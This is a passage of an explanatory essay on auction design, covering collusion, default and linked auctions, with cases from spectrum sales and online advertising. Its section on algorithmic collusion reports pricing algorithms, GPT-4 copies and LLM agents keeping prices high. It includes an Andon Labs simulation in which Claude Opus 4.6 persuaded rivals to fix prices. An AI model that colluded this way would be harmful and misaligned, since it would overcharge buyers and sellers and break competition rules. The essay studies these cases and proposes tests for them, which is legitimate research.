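Bidders in an ascending auction for several items can communicate through their bids. In October 1999, Germany sold ten blocks of spectrum and required each new bid to exceed the last by at least 10 per cent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. As Klemperer points out, 18.18 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20. Mannesmann's only serious rival, T-Mobil, bid 20 million on the first five blocks and did not bid on the other five. The auction ended after two rounds, and each firm got half the spectrum at the same low price. One of T-Mobil's managers said there had been no agreement, but the company had understood Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

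Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, analysed the same sale and concluded that the low price was the game's only perfect equilibrium, meaning the only outcome consistent with each firm acting in its own interest at every stage. If they are right, the rules mattered more than the opening bid. Both firms could see where a bidding war would lead and had good reason to stop early, so a ban on signals would not have helped much.

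Bidders can also use bids to threaten rivals. In an American spectrum auction in 1996–97, US West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences on which McLeod had been leading. The last three digits of each bid matched the Rochester lot number. McLeod gave up Rochester and then outbid US West on the Iowa licences, so the threat cost US West nothing.

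Some sealed-bid auctions have built-in threats too, as Klemperer describes for sales of many identical units at a single price. In a simple version, ten units are for sale and everyone pays the highest losing bid. Ada and Ben both bid 100 for each of five units and nothing for a sixth. No bid loses, so they pay zero, or the reserve price if there is one. To win a sixth unit, Ben must outbid one of Ada's bids of 100. That bid then becomes the highest losing bid, and he pays 100 for every unit.

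Klemperer thinks that the law can rarely prevent this kind of behaviour, and that governments should redesign the auction instead. One of his proposals, the Anglo-Dutch auction, starts with ascending bids and ends with a sealed first-price round among the last few bidders, who can then betray one another.

### What theory can rescue

The simplest protection is a reserve price. Suppose again that two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 120. With a reserve of 60, a competitive second-price auction earns the seller 50 on average. If the bidders collude, they pay the reserve whenever at least one of them values the item above 60. This happens three times out of four, so the seller still earns 45 on average, compared with nothing if there were no reserve.

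Graham and Marshall found that the seller's best reserve rises with the size of the ring. In this example, the best reserve against a ring of two is about 69, and the seller earns 46. If ten bidders competed, the seller would earn 98. If all ten formed a ring, the seller would earn 60 with the reserve still at 60, but 86 with a reserve of 94. A seller who can estimate the ring's size and the distribution of values can therefore limit the loss.

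Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim went further in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006). They showed that in many settings with risk-neutral participants, collusion need not cost the seller anything. One way to see how this can work is to charge bidders a total that does not depend on their bids. Without a reserve, the two-bidder auction above earns 40 on average. Let Ada and Ben report *v<sub>A</sub>* and *v<sub>B</sub>*, give the item to whoever reports more, and charge Ada

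$$\frac{v_A^2}{240} - \frac{v_B^2}{240} + 20.$$

Ben's payment follows the same rule with the roles reversed. If their values are 100 and 80, Ada pays 35 and Ben pays 5. Whatever they report, the payments add up to 40, so no joint lie can reduce the seller's income. Ben's term averages 20, which cancels the constant, so Ada's expected payment is the same as it would be in a second-price auction with the same value. So if Ben reports honestly, Ada still does best on average by doing the same.

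The mechanism gains this security by giving up strategy-proofness, because it relies on both bidders believing in the assumed distribution of values. Ben pays 5 and gets nothing, so he would have been better off not taking part. The 2006 results assume that bidders collude only after they have committed to take part. *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions* (2009), by Che and Kim, also lets rings decide which of their members take part. The seller can still earn as much as without collusion if at least one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best ordinary auction would sometimes leave the item unsold. These designs exploit ring members' ignorance of one another's values. AI bidders that could prove their values to one another, for example by opening their code to inspection, would not have that weakness.

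On a blockchain, the person running the auction may collude with bidders. Users bid to have their transactions included in the next block, and whoever assembles the block (the miner, on some networks) chooses which to include. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that when block space is limited, no useful fee auction can both make honest bidding always best for each user and ensure that the miner and a single user never gain by colluding.

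It helps to try the obvious candidates with room for one transaction, which Ada values at 100 and Ben at 80.

- If Ada pays the miner the second-highest bid, the miner can pay Ben to bid 99.
- If the network destroys that payment, the miner gains nothing from a high price, and Ada can pay him to ignore Ben's bid.
- If the network fixes and destroys a fee of 50 and draws a winner by lot, Ada can pay the miner to choose her.
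- If the highest bid wins at that fixed fee, Ben does best by bidding far above 80.

A fixed fee that the network destroys satisfies both requirements when there is enough room for everyone, but the miner earns nothing from it. Chung and Shi also study weaker requirements, which assume that overbidding and fake bids cost something, and find mechanisms that meet them.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

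Research on collusion by software began mostly with pricing. Emilio Calvano and three colleagues (2020) had simple learning algorithms compete as sellers. Each algorithm kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the last round's prices, and updated it by trial and error. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. Their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to higher prices over several rounds. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behaviour, which limits what the result implies for real firms.

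High prices alone don't prove that algorithms have learned to punish. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) argued that some seemingly collusive outcomes arise because algorithms stop exploring too early, and that a regulator who intervenes during learning can correct them.

First-price auctions usually resist a ring with side payments better than second-price auctions do, but they can do worse when the bidders are algorithms that learn only from results. In Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz's *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), learning algorithms bid well below their values in repeated first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. In a first-price auction, the best reply to a low bid is to bid one step more, which lets the algorithms settle on low bids again after a burst of experiments. In a second-price auction, a higher bid doesn't raise the bidder's own price,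 so a bidder gains nothing by lowering its bid. Telling bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auction more competitive.

Language models can collude without being trained to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The prompts told the models to seek long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices settled well above the competitive level, and rewording the prompt slightly raised them further. The researchers traced part of the effect to concerns about price wars in the models' written plans. They found similar results in auctions.

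All of this collusion was tacit. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) compared language-model sellers that could message one another with sellers that could not. Those that could were more likely to collude, though the tendency varied between models and with pressure from simulated authorities. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported an explicit case. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business with instructions to make as much money as it could, persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices. This was one simulation, and the model may have treated it as a game, but it colluded without a learning period or special prompt.

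### What would settle the question

Sellers need to know how much revenue each format loses to capable bidders who can both learn and talk. An experiment could measure this by giving the same AI agents the same values in first-price, second-price and Anglo-Dutch auctions. In some runs the agents would have only the bids to learn from. In others they would also have a private channel, or a way to pay one another or register twice. Researchers would compare revenue with the competitive level and with what the reserve price alone secures. In the two-bidder example, the competitive level is 50 and the reserve alone secures 45, so a ring could cost the seller at most 5, and setting the reserve carefully might be worth more than a new format.

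The same agents should also be tested in a Che–Kim mechanism, with the freedom to stay out and to show one another their values. If revenue held up, the mechanism would protect sellers against a kind of ring that the theory has not yet covered. For real sales, the best evidence would be more records like the stamp dealers', from markets where software does the bidding, because it is seldom possible to tell from prices alone whether bidders agreed to hold prices down or learned to do so without an agreement.

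## What happens when winners can default or withdraw?

A single winner can undo an auction by refusing to pay, whereas a bidding ring needs at least two members. The second-price theorem assumes that the winner pays. If the winner can walk away, the seller is in effect selling an option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy at a set price. An option can be worth more than the item's average value.

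### Why a deposit of 10 leads to a bid of 140

Suppose Ada is bidding for a radio licence that is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, so it is worth 100 on average. Nobody learns which until after the sale. Every bidder pays a deposit of 10, and a winner who backs out loses only the deposit.

Say she wins at a price *p*. If the licence turns out to be worth 150, she pays and gains 150 − *p*. If it turns out to be worth 50, paying would leave her *p* − 50 down, so at any price above 60 she does better to give up the deposit. On average she gains

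$$\tfrac{1}{2}(150 - p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = \frac{140 - p}{2}.$$

Her expected gain is positive at every price below 140, so her best bid in a second-price auction is 140. If the highest rival bid is 120, she wins and expects to gain 10, whereas she would have lost the auction by bidding the licence's average value of 100. With a deposit *D* of up to 50, her best bid is 150 − *D*. It falls to 100 only when the deposit reaches 50, the amount she would lose by paying 100 for a licence worth 50.

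Letting winners default does not always hurt the seller. Two bidders like Ada push the price to 140, which the seller collects half the time. The other half of the time, it keeps a deposit of 10 and gets back a licence worth 50. If it can resell the licence at once for 50, it earns 100 on average, as much as it would from honest bidders. If the licence sits idle until it is worth nothing, the average falls to 75. The damage therefore depends mainly on what happens between the default and the resale. In the laboratory auctions of *Common value auctions with default*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, people did bid more aggressively when they could default, and the auctioneer always earned more when they could not.

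### Why the poorest bidder may win

What a firm can lose also depends on what it owns. If the seller lets winners pay later without interest and takes everything a defaulter owns, Ada's formula applies with the firm's wealth in place of the deposit. A firm with wealth of 10 will bid 140, one with 30 will bid 120, and one with 50 or more will bid 100. The poorest firm wins, and it defaults whenever the licence turns out to be worth 50.

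Zheng (2001), in *High Bids and Broke Winners*, proved a more general version. In his model, the item is worth either a known sum or nothing, and a firm must borrow whatever its own funds don't cover. Poor firms have less to lose from bankruptcy but more interest to pay, so the result depends on the interest rate. If θ is the chance that the item is worthless, the poorest firms bid the most whenever the rate is below

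$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

If the item has a one-in-five chance of being worthless, the threshold is 25 per cent. Above it, the firms with the least money no longer bid the most. Zheng mainly analyses first-price auctions, but he notes that the same reversal occurs in second-price auctions. He also shows that a seller can profit by lending at slightly below the market rate, because poorer firms then bid more and force richer firms to raise their bids. If the rate is too low, however, the firm least able to pay wins. In *The Default-Prone U.S. Toxic Asset Auction Plan*, Zheng (2009) predicted the same problem for a Treasury scheme that would have lent bidders money to buy troubled bank assets.

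### Australia's ladder of bids

*Selling Spectrum Rights* (John McMillan, 1994) describes how the Australian government sold two satellite television licences by sealed bids in April 1993. Two little-known companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with bids of 212 million and 177 million Australian dollars, far more than anyone had expected. The rules required no deposit and set no penalty for default. Each company had submitted a series of bids about 5 million apart, so when the winners didn't pay, the next-highest bids were also theirs, and they defaulted on one after another. Ucom ended up with both licences, for 117 million and 77 million.

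A firm that has submitted several bids at different prices can default on its highest bids until the next one down belongs to a rival. It then pays only slightly more than the rival offered, as in a second-price auction, and it can still default on that bid if it changes its mind. The top bids cost nothing and keep competitors out while the firm decides. Together, the two licences sold for half of what the winners had first offered.

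### NextWave and the bankruptcy court

Congress wanted small companies to share in the American spectrum sales, so the FCC reserved one band, the C block, for smaller firms and let winners pay over ten years at an interest rate tied to Treasury bonds. Winning bids in the spring 1996 auction totaled 10.2 billion dollars. Zheng points out that this was almost three times as much per consumer as in earlier sales of similar frequencies, and that the FCC collected almost none of it in the following years.

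NextWave, a start-up, was the largest winner, with bids of $4.74 billion. It paid a tenth of that in advance, signed notes for the rest and filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

- In 1999 a bankruptcy court cut its debt to 1.02 billion, on the ground that the licences had lost value before NextWave became bound to pay for them. An appeals court overturned the ruling later that year.
- In January 2000 the FCC cancelled the licences and prepared to sell them again. By January 2001 other companies had bid nearly 16 billion for them.
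- In June 2001 another appeals court ruled that the cancellation was illegal. The bankruptcy code forbids a government agency to revoke a licence solely because a bankrupt holder has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can wipe out.
- In January 2003 the Supreme Court agreed, by eight votes to one, and the bids of 2001 came to nothing.

NextWave later sold some of the licences to the phone company Cingular for $1.4 billion, and Verizon Wireless bought what was left of the company in 2005 for about $3 billion. Zheng's model is too optimistic for the seller, because it assumes that a bidder who defaults gives up the item. NextWave kept the licences while it was bankrupt, so for a down payment of $474 million it could wait several years to see whether their value recovered.

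### AWS-3, 2014 to 2026

After the C block, the FCC replaced instalment plans with discounts for small firms, called bidding credits. In the auction of the AWS-3 band, which opened in November 2014, a firm with average revenues below 15 million dollars could get a 25 percent discount on its winning bids. Under the rules, an applicant had to count the revenues of any company that controlled it. Applicants certified their own eligibility, and the FCC checked it only after the auction.

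The D.C. Circuit's *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017) describes what followed. Two firms, Northstar and SNR, were formed eight and fourteen days before the application deadline, with no officers, directors or revenues. The satellite-television company DISH owned 85 per cent of each. The two firms together won 702 of 1,614 licences with bids of 13.3 billion dollars and asked for 3.3 billion in credits. DISH had financed about 98 per cent of the bids, according to the same court's second ruling, *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The firms had also agreed to terms that left them little choice but to sell themselves to DISH after five years. In August 2015 the FCC found that DISH controlled both firms and refused the credits.

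The two firms then kept some licences at full price and defaulted on 197, including those for New York, Boston and Chicago. An FCC rule, set out in the FCC's *Notice of Interim Default Payment Obligation for Auction 97 Licenses* (2015), fixes what a defaulter owes. If *b* is the defaulted bid and *s* the price at the next sale, the payment was

$$\max(0,\; b - s) + 0.15 \times \min(b, s).$$

Suppose a firm values a licence at 75 and bids 100, expecting the discount. If the FCC refuses the discount, paying in full costs the firm 25. Defaulting costs 15 if the licence later sells for 100 or more, but 36.25 if it sells for 75. The firm therefore expects to lose less by defaulting only if it expects a resale price above about 88. It can choose licence by licence, keeping those it expects to fall in price and defaulting on those it expects to hold their price. Nothing in the court records shows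 that SNR and Northstar reasoned this way, and they told the FCC that they could not afford everything they had won.

The FCC could not know *s* until it held another sale, so it took 15 per cent of the defaulted bids at once, 181.6 million dollars from SNR and 333.9 million from Northstar. The defaulted bids therefore totalled about 3.44 billion dollars. The FCC also worried that SNR might be unable to cover a large shortfall, and obtained a guaranty from DISH. The licences SNR kept would end automatically if their share of the final payment went unpaid, even if another company had bought them by then.

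The next sale came eleven years later. The firms went to court twice and lost on the credits both times, although the first ruling gave them a chance to revise their contracts with DISH. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2023. By then the FCC's authority to hold auctions had lapsed, and Congress did not order a new sale until December 2024. In May 2026 the FCC and EchoStar, which now owns DISH, agreed that the company would owe more only if the sale raised less than $2.9 billion.

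Bidding from 2 to 23 June 2026 raised $3.57 billion for 200 licences, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Of these, 197 were the defaulted licences. On 8 July the FCC (2026) wrote to EchoStar that the settlement amount was zero and the two firms owed nothing more.

In nominal terms, the government got its price and kept about 516 million in default payments. But the rule charges no interest for the delay. At 4 per cent interest, 3.44 billion in 2015 would have grown to about 5.3 billion by 2026. The new bids and the default payments, with interest on the default payments, come to about 4.4 billion, roughly 0.9 billion less. The spectrum also went unused for eleven years.

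### Taking a bid back before the auction ends

In its ascending auctions of many licences, the FCC let firms withdraw standing high bids because a firm that needs two licences together can end up winning only one. The firm had to pay the difference if the licence finally sold for less than the withdrawn bid. After withdrawing a bid of 20, it owed 2 if the licence sold for 18, and nothing if it sold for 20 or more.

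This gave firms a cheap way to keep their bidding rights under the activity rule while hiding their real targets, since they could bid on other licences and withdraw later. Firms could also use withdrawals to send messages, as they did with the coded bids described earlier. For example, a firm could outbid a rival on a licence the firm did not want, then withdraw the bid once the rival had stopped competing with it elsewhere.

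In 1997 the FCC acknowledged that some firms might withdraw bids merely to delay the close of a sale, and told its staff to restrict the practice. In many later auctions each bidder could withdraw in no more than two rounds. The limit gives bidders fewer chances to signal through withdrawals, but it also gives firms assembling a package fewer chances to drop licences if they can't complete it, so they may bid less. Withdrawal payments can take years to settle. Some bidders in the 2014–15 sale withdrew from licences that then went unsold, and the FCC could calculate their final payments only after June 2026.

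### What the safeguards cost

A deposit of 50 restored honest bidding in the first example, but a firm with only 30 cannot pay it. If only one bidder remains, that bidder pays the reserve price, or nothing if there is no reserve. So sellers usually ask for a smaller deposit at the start and a larger one from winners. The FCC's *Bidder Payment/Refund* (2026) shows that AT&T deposited 16.3 million dollars in 2026 and won licences for 120.8 million. Winners then had about two weeks to raise their deposits to 20 per cent of their winning bids, a rule the FCC says it has so far enforced without exception.

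A default payment can deter default without a large deposit. In Ada's example, suppose she wins at 140, the licence proves to be worth 50 and the next sale brings 50. If she defaulted, the FCC's rule would charge her the 90 shortfall plus a percentage of the 50, which is more than the 90 she would lose by paying for the licence. She has no reason to default, so her best bid returns to 100. The rule fails if she doesn't have the 90, and a company formed eight days before the deadline may have no money.

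Sellers can check bidders' finances first or require a bank to guarantee the bidder's obligations. In a notice about a programme that subsidises mobile networks, the FCC (2015) treated winners as in default unless they filed a bank's letter of credit and a lawyer's opinion letter. The opinion letter addresses the risk NextWave had exposed, that a bankruptcy court could seize the security. A bank charges for its letter and may refuse a start-up. Checking every applicant's ownership in advance also takes time, and only 31 of the 70 firms that qualified for the 2014 auction won anything.

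Rules that exclude past defaulters can also keep out honest firms. Before the 2014 sale, three industry bodies, including NTCA, sought an interim waiver of the FCC's "former defaulter" rule. A year later, the FCC confirmed that SNR's default would not bar it, its investors or their affiliates from future auctions.

EchoStar had argued that the stricter credit rules for 2026 might drive bidders away, and the FCC replied that it wanted to stop large companies from gaming the credits, according to a report reposted on longform.social. The FCC's *Public Reporting System* shows that seventeen firms qualified and that the winners' discounts came to only 541,250 dollars. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T took 194 of the 200 licences, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. These results fit EchoStar's warning, but the sale was also much smaller than the first,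 and large carriers had dominated the spectrum market for years.

### Unforeseeable, or merely left out?

The designers of the Australian auction did not account for default. Sellers had asked for deposits in ordinary tenders long before 1993, and requiring them needed no new theory. The FCC, which McMillan advised, required deposits in its first auctions in 1994, after the loss in Australia.

The NextWave case is harder to judge because the FCC had foreseen default and written rules for it. It had not allowed for a bankruptcy court that could stop it from taking the licences back, and two appeals courts disagreed about whether the FCC had the right to do so. A lawyer could have warned in 1995 that the rules might conflict with bankruptcy law, but nobody could have been sure how the courts would rule. The FCC stopped offering instalment plans for new auctions in 1997, after C-block winners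 had begun to fail.

The main safeguards in AWS-3 were in place before the bidding. The FCC had warned as early as 1994 that an investor might combine debt with a right to sell to force a small firm to sell itself to the investor, and the rules already contained the default formula. The FCC refused the credits, and the firms paid what the formula required. But the designers did not account for the time a resale might take. The changes for 2026 raised the extra charge from 15 to 20 per cent and tightened the credits, but still included no charge for delay.

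### What would settle the question

It is still unclear how many honest bidders a given safeguard drives away for each default it prevents. We cannot learn this from the FCC's history, because the bands, the rules and the state of the industry changed together. A government that sells many similar things, such as surplus vehicles or small plots of land, could set the deposit at random for each sale and record the number of bidders, the price, the defaults and the months until resale. If a deposit of 20 per cent cut defaults sharply and deterred few bidders, sellers would have little reason to ask for less.

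Such a trial would show how ordinary buyers behave. To learn what a more capable bidder might do, a seller could run a test auction in which AI agents bid and can also set up companies, borrow money and choose which company signs the contract. If the agents learned to bid through companies with no assets, the seller would see which safeguards still worked when there was nothing to seize from a defaulter.

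## Do guarantees hold when several auctions are linked?

A bidder can lose money by bidding honestly in two strategy-proof auctions at the same time, even if she pays her debts and colludes with nobody.

Suppose two sellers auction the same model of camera in separate second-price auctions that close at the same time. Tara values one camera at 10 and has no use for a second. The highest rival bid is 6 in each auction. If she bids her true value of 10 in both, she wins both cameras, pays 12 and loses 2. If she had entered only one auction, she would have gained 4.

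Entering only one auction isn't always right either. Say the highest rival bid in each auction is 6 with probability *q* and 12 otherwise, independently. Entering one earns her 4*q* on average. Bidding 10 in both earns

$$2q(1-q)\cdot 4 \;-\; q^2\cdot 2 \;=\; 8q - 10q^2,$$

which is better only when *q* is below 0.4. Her best bids therefore depend on what she expects other people to bid, and a second-price auction was supposed to spare her that guess. The theorem about each auction still holds, but it assumes that she knows what the item is worth to her, and the value of one camera now depends on whether she wins the other.

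Items that are valuable only together cause the opposite problem. Umar wants two adjoining plots of land, worth 20 to him as a pair and nothing separately. The highest rival bids are 6 and 12. If he bids 10 on each, he wins one plot for 6 and cannot use it, although he could have had both for 18. If he bids 20 on each, he gets the pair for 18, but he would have lost 4 if both rival bids had been 12.

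A single VCG auction for both cameras would solve Tara's problem. She would report the same value, 10, for one camera or two, win one and pay 6. But somebody has to run that auction, and Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) note in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* that different sellers on eBay, or competing exchanges for online advertisements, have no common organiser and would have to agree on how to divide the revenue.

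Merging the sales can also give a poor result if winners pay their own bids. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example, described here with 100 licences. Two national firms each value the full set at 1 million and anything less at nothing. A hundred local firms each value a different single licence at 1 million. If the national firms each bid 1 million for the full set and the local firms bid nothing, no firm can gain by changing its own bid, because no local firm can outbid a national one alone at a profit. The licences then create 1 million of value, when they would have created 100 million in the hands of the local firms. A better rule divides each bid by the square root of the number of licences it covers before ranking it. A national bid then counts as 100,000, and any local firm can beat it alone.

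### A floor under total value

Truthfulness doesn't hold when auctions run side by side, so computer scientists have studied which guarantees do. They usually measure total value, the sum of what the items are worth to the people who get them, and compare the total in the worst equilibrium with the total in the best possible allocation.

A short argument shows that in first-price auctions without complements (items that are worth more together), every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Suppose the best allocation gives Tara a camera worth 10 to her. She could switch to bidding 5 on that camera and nothing elsewhere. If every rival bids below 5, she wins and gains 5. If some rival bids 5 or more, the camera's seller already collects at least 5. Either way, her gain from this bid plus the seller's current revenue is at least 5, half her value.

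In equilibrium, Tara does at least as well as she would with the fallback. The same is true of every bidder and the item she would get in the best allocation, so the bidders' gains plus the sellers' revenue are at least half the best possible total. That sum equals the total value the bidders receive, because the payments cancel. Each item's price enters the sum once, so the result is the same whether one seller runs all the auctions or fifty sellers run one each.

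Syrgkanis and Tardos turned this kind of argument into a general property called smoothness. Write *b* for the current bids, *b<sub>i</sub>\** for bidder *i*'s fallback, *u<sub>i</sub>* for her gain and OPT for the best possible total value. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if the fallbacks, each chosen without knowing the others' bids, always satisfy

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\text{OPT} - \mu\,\text{Revenue}(b).$$

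Every equilibrium of a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism achieves at least λ/max(1, μ) of the best possible total value. The main theorem is that when many such mechanisms run simultaneously, the whole market is also (λ, μ)-smooth, provided that the outcome of one never makes the outcome of another more valuable to a bidder. When the mechanisms run one after another, the guaranteed share is λ/(μ + 1) if each bidder values only the best thing she wins.

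The fallback of bidding half gives λ = ½ and μ = 1. A better, randomized fallback raises λ to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. For example, if the best allocation would be worth $1 million to the buyers, the allocation in any equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions is worth at least $632,000 to them on average, even though the sellers never coordinate. The guarantee doesn't cover revenue, which can be close to zero, and Tara can still end up with two cameras. It also assumes that bidders act separately.

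Second-price auctions need a further assumption. The bid of 200 that protected the ring's choice of Ben also deters Ada when there is no ring. She values the item at 100, so she may as well bid nothing, and neither bidder gains by changing. If the item is worth only 1 to Ben, the sale creates 1 per cent of the value it could have. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) therefore assumes that no bidder's bids on any set of items add up to more than the set is worth to them. Then every equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions achieves at least a quarter of the best total value, if there are no complements. Tara's bids of 10 and 10 look honest but break the assumption, because the two cameras together are worth only 10 to her. The result also requires bidders' values to be independent. When values are correlated, the guaranteed share can shrink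 as the number of bidders grows.

The fallback argument fails when items are complements. Umar's fallback would be to bid 5 on each plot, a total of half the pair's value. If nobody else wants one plot and a rival bids 6 on the other, he pays 5 for a plot that is useless on its own. His loss of 5 plus the sellers' revenue of 6 comes to 1, but 10 is required for the argument to work. Feldman and colleagues cite a proof that with *m* items the share of value achieved can fall to the order of 1/√*m*.

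### When software bids for advertisers

Online advertising links more auctions than any other market described here. A platform may run a separate auction each time somebody loads a page, and no advertiser can bid in millions of auctions by hand. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) describes the usual solution, where the advertiser sets a goal and some limits and software places the bids. The platform often supplies this software. It also predicts how much each ad slot is worth to the advertiser, as *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) explains, so the advertiser can misstate only its budget or target.

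A common target is a minimum return on spending. If *v<sub>j</sub>* is the value of slot *j*, *p<sub>j</sub>* its price and *T* the most the advertiser will pay on average per unit of value, the software tries to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{j \text{ won}} v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \text{ won}} p_j \;\le\; T \sum_{j \text{ won}} v_j.$$

This goal alone makes honest bidding a mistake in a second-price auction. Suppose *T* is 1 and two slots, each worth 10, cost 2 and 16. Bids of 10 win only the cheap one. Bids of 17 win both for a total of 18, which meets the target because the slots are worth 20. An advertiser who cared about profit would refuse the second slot, which loses 6, but the software is instructed to maximise value. Its best method is to multiply every value by the same number, here 1.7, and bid the result, so that it buys every slot that costs less than 1.7 per unit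 of value.

These inflated bids raise prices for everybody else, whose software then adjusts. There may be several stable outcomes, as in an example from *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2022). Vera values two slots at 2 and 1, Will values them at 1 and 2, and both have a *T* of 1.

- If Vera's software bids 5 and 2.5 and Will's bids 1 and 2, Vera wins both slots for 3, exactly what they are worth to her. Will could win his favourite only by paying 2.5 for something worth 2.
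- With the roles reversed, Will wins both and Vera gets nothing.
- If both double their values, each wins their favourite slot for 2.

The two advertisers report the same targets in all three cases, but Vera ends up with 3, 0 or 2. The total value is 4 at best and 3 in the lopsided cases. According to *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), Aggarwal and two colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that every such equilibrium of parallel second-price auctions achieves at least half of the best possible total, when each advertiser's share is counted as the most it would be willing to pay.

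### Misstating the target

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, asked whether advertisers do best by telling their bidding software their real budgets and return targets. They call an auction truthful if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after any false one. First-price and second-price auctions both fail this test for budgets and for return targets. So does every auction that is truthful in the ordinary sense, treats bidders alike and gives the same result when all bids rise in proportion. The incentive to lie weakens when advertisers value the same slots highly and so compete hard for all of them.

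Vera's case shows how strict the test is. If she reports a *T* of 0.9, her software may spend only 2.7. Winning both slots would cost her at least 3, so she can no longer win both.

| Vera reports | Value in her worst equilibrium | Value in her best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 (true) | 0 | 3 |
| *T* = 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

The auction fails because the test compares the 0 in the first row with the 2 in the second. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, instead compare the worst outcomes with each other, or the best outcomes with each other. Under either comparison Vera has no reason to lie, and they prove that this holds for second-price auctions in general when the software can choose each bid separately. When the software must use one multiplier for all slots, as is common, they prove this only for two advertisers.

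An advertiser deciding what to report today may care less about the best and worst cases than about how the market will change from its current state. Li and Tang traced such changes in a simulated market with second-price auctions. One advertiser reported a stricter target, so its software bid less. Two competitors whose prices were linked to its bids lowered their bids in step. A fourth advertiser then paid less for its own slots, which left it room under its target to bid more aggressively. This raised the prices of the two competitors' other slots. To stay within their targets, the competitors gave up part of what they had been winning. Some of it went to the first advertiser, which ended up with more value than before.

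Li and Tang blame the second-price rule itself, because the runner-up's bid sets the winner's price, so a change in one bid affects another advertiser. In a first-price auction, software with a return target can bid the advertiser's limit on every slot. No advertiser's bid then depends on anyone else's, and reporting a stricter target can only lose slots. Vera and Will would each win their favourite. Alimohammadi and colleagues likewise found first-price auctions truthful when the software uses a single multiplier, although an advertiser might still gain by splitting its campaign in two and giving each half a different limit. In November 2021 Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price but did not change those for search and shopping. Li and Tang suspect that problems like these were part of the reason.

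Recent work has extended guarantees on total value further than guarantees on honesty. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) proves that simultaneous first-price auctions achieve at least half of the best possible total value when bidders have no budgets and at least a third when they do. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which auctions are truthful when a profit-seeking bidder's value and return target are both private. A bidder who values an item at 100 and insists on getting back twice what it spends can pay at most 50. The outcome of a truthful auction depends almost entirely on that cap unless the item can be awarded by lottery, in which case the bidder's value matters as well. This result covers one item in one auction, so it leaves the linked case open.

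All of these bounds describe equilibria, and real bidding software may never reach one. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) cites a proof that the software may not settle at an equilibrium even when one exists. Li and Tang show that finding even an approximate equilibrium of their second-price market is as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

### Composition in cryptography

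Cryptographers also found that protocols that were secure alone could fail when run alongside others. Ran Canetti addressed this problem with universal composability, a definition of security he first circulated in 2000. It compares the real protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job perfectly. It also includes an "environment", which stands for everything else that might be running. The environment chooses the participants' inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. A protocol is secure only if no efficient environment can distinguish the real protocol from the trusted party with a simulated attacker. Designers can therefore put a secure protocol inside any larger system and analyse that system as if the trusted party were in the protocol's place.

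Some basic tasks, including locking bids so that bidders can check the auctioneer, cannot meet this definition without help such as a random string that everybody trusts.

A universally composable protocol could run Tara's two auctions without an auctioneer and behave exactly like two honest auctions. She would still lose 2, because her loss came from auctions that were already honest. Universal composability ensures that a protocol imitates the trusted party in any setting, but not that the trusted party's rules are good for people who also have business elsewhere.

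Mechanism design has no full equivalent because an incentive guarantee depends on what participants want, which depends on everything else they hold or trade. Bidders can account for some outside interests in an honest bid. If losing an auction brings Ada 50 from another source, winning is worth only 50 more to her than losing, so her honest bid is 50. This doesn't work when the outside payoff depends on, for example, the result of another auction that is still open or the price a rival pays, because a bid can't express that dependence. Ben had such an interest when he bid 99 to leave Ada with less money for the next sale, and so does anyone with a position that profits from moving a price. A definition that required honest bids to be best whatever else the bidders owned would therefore exclude even the second-price auction.

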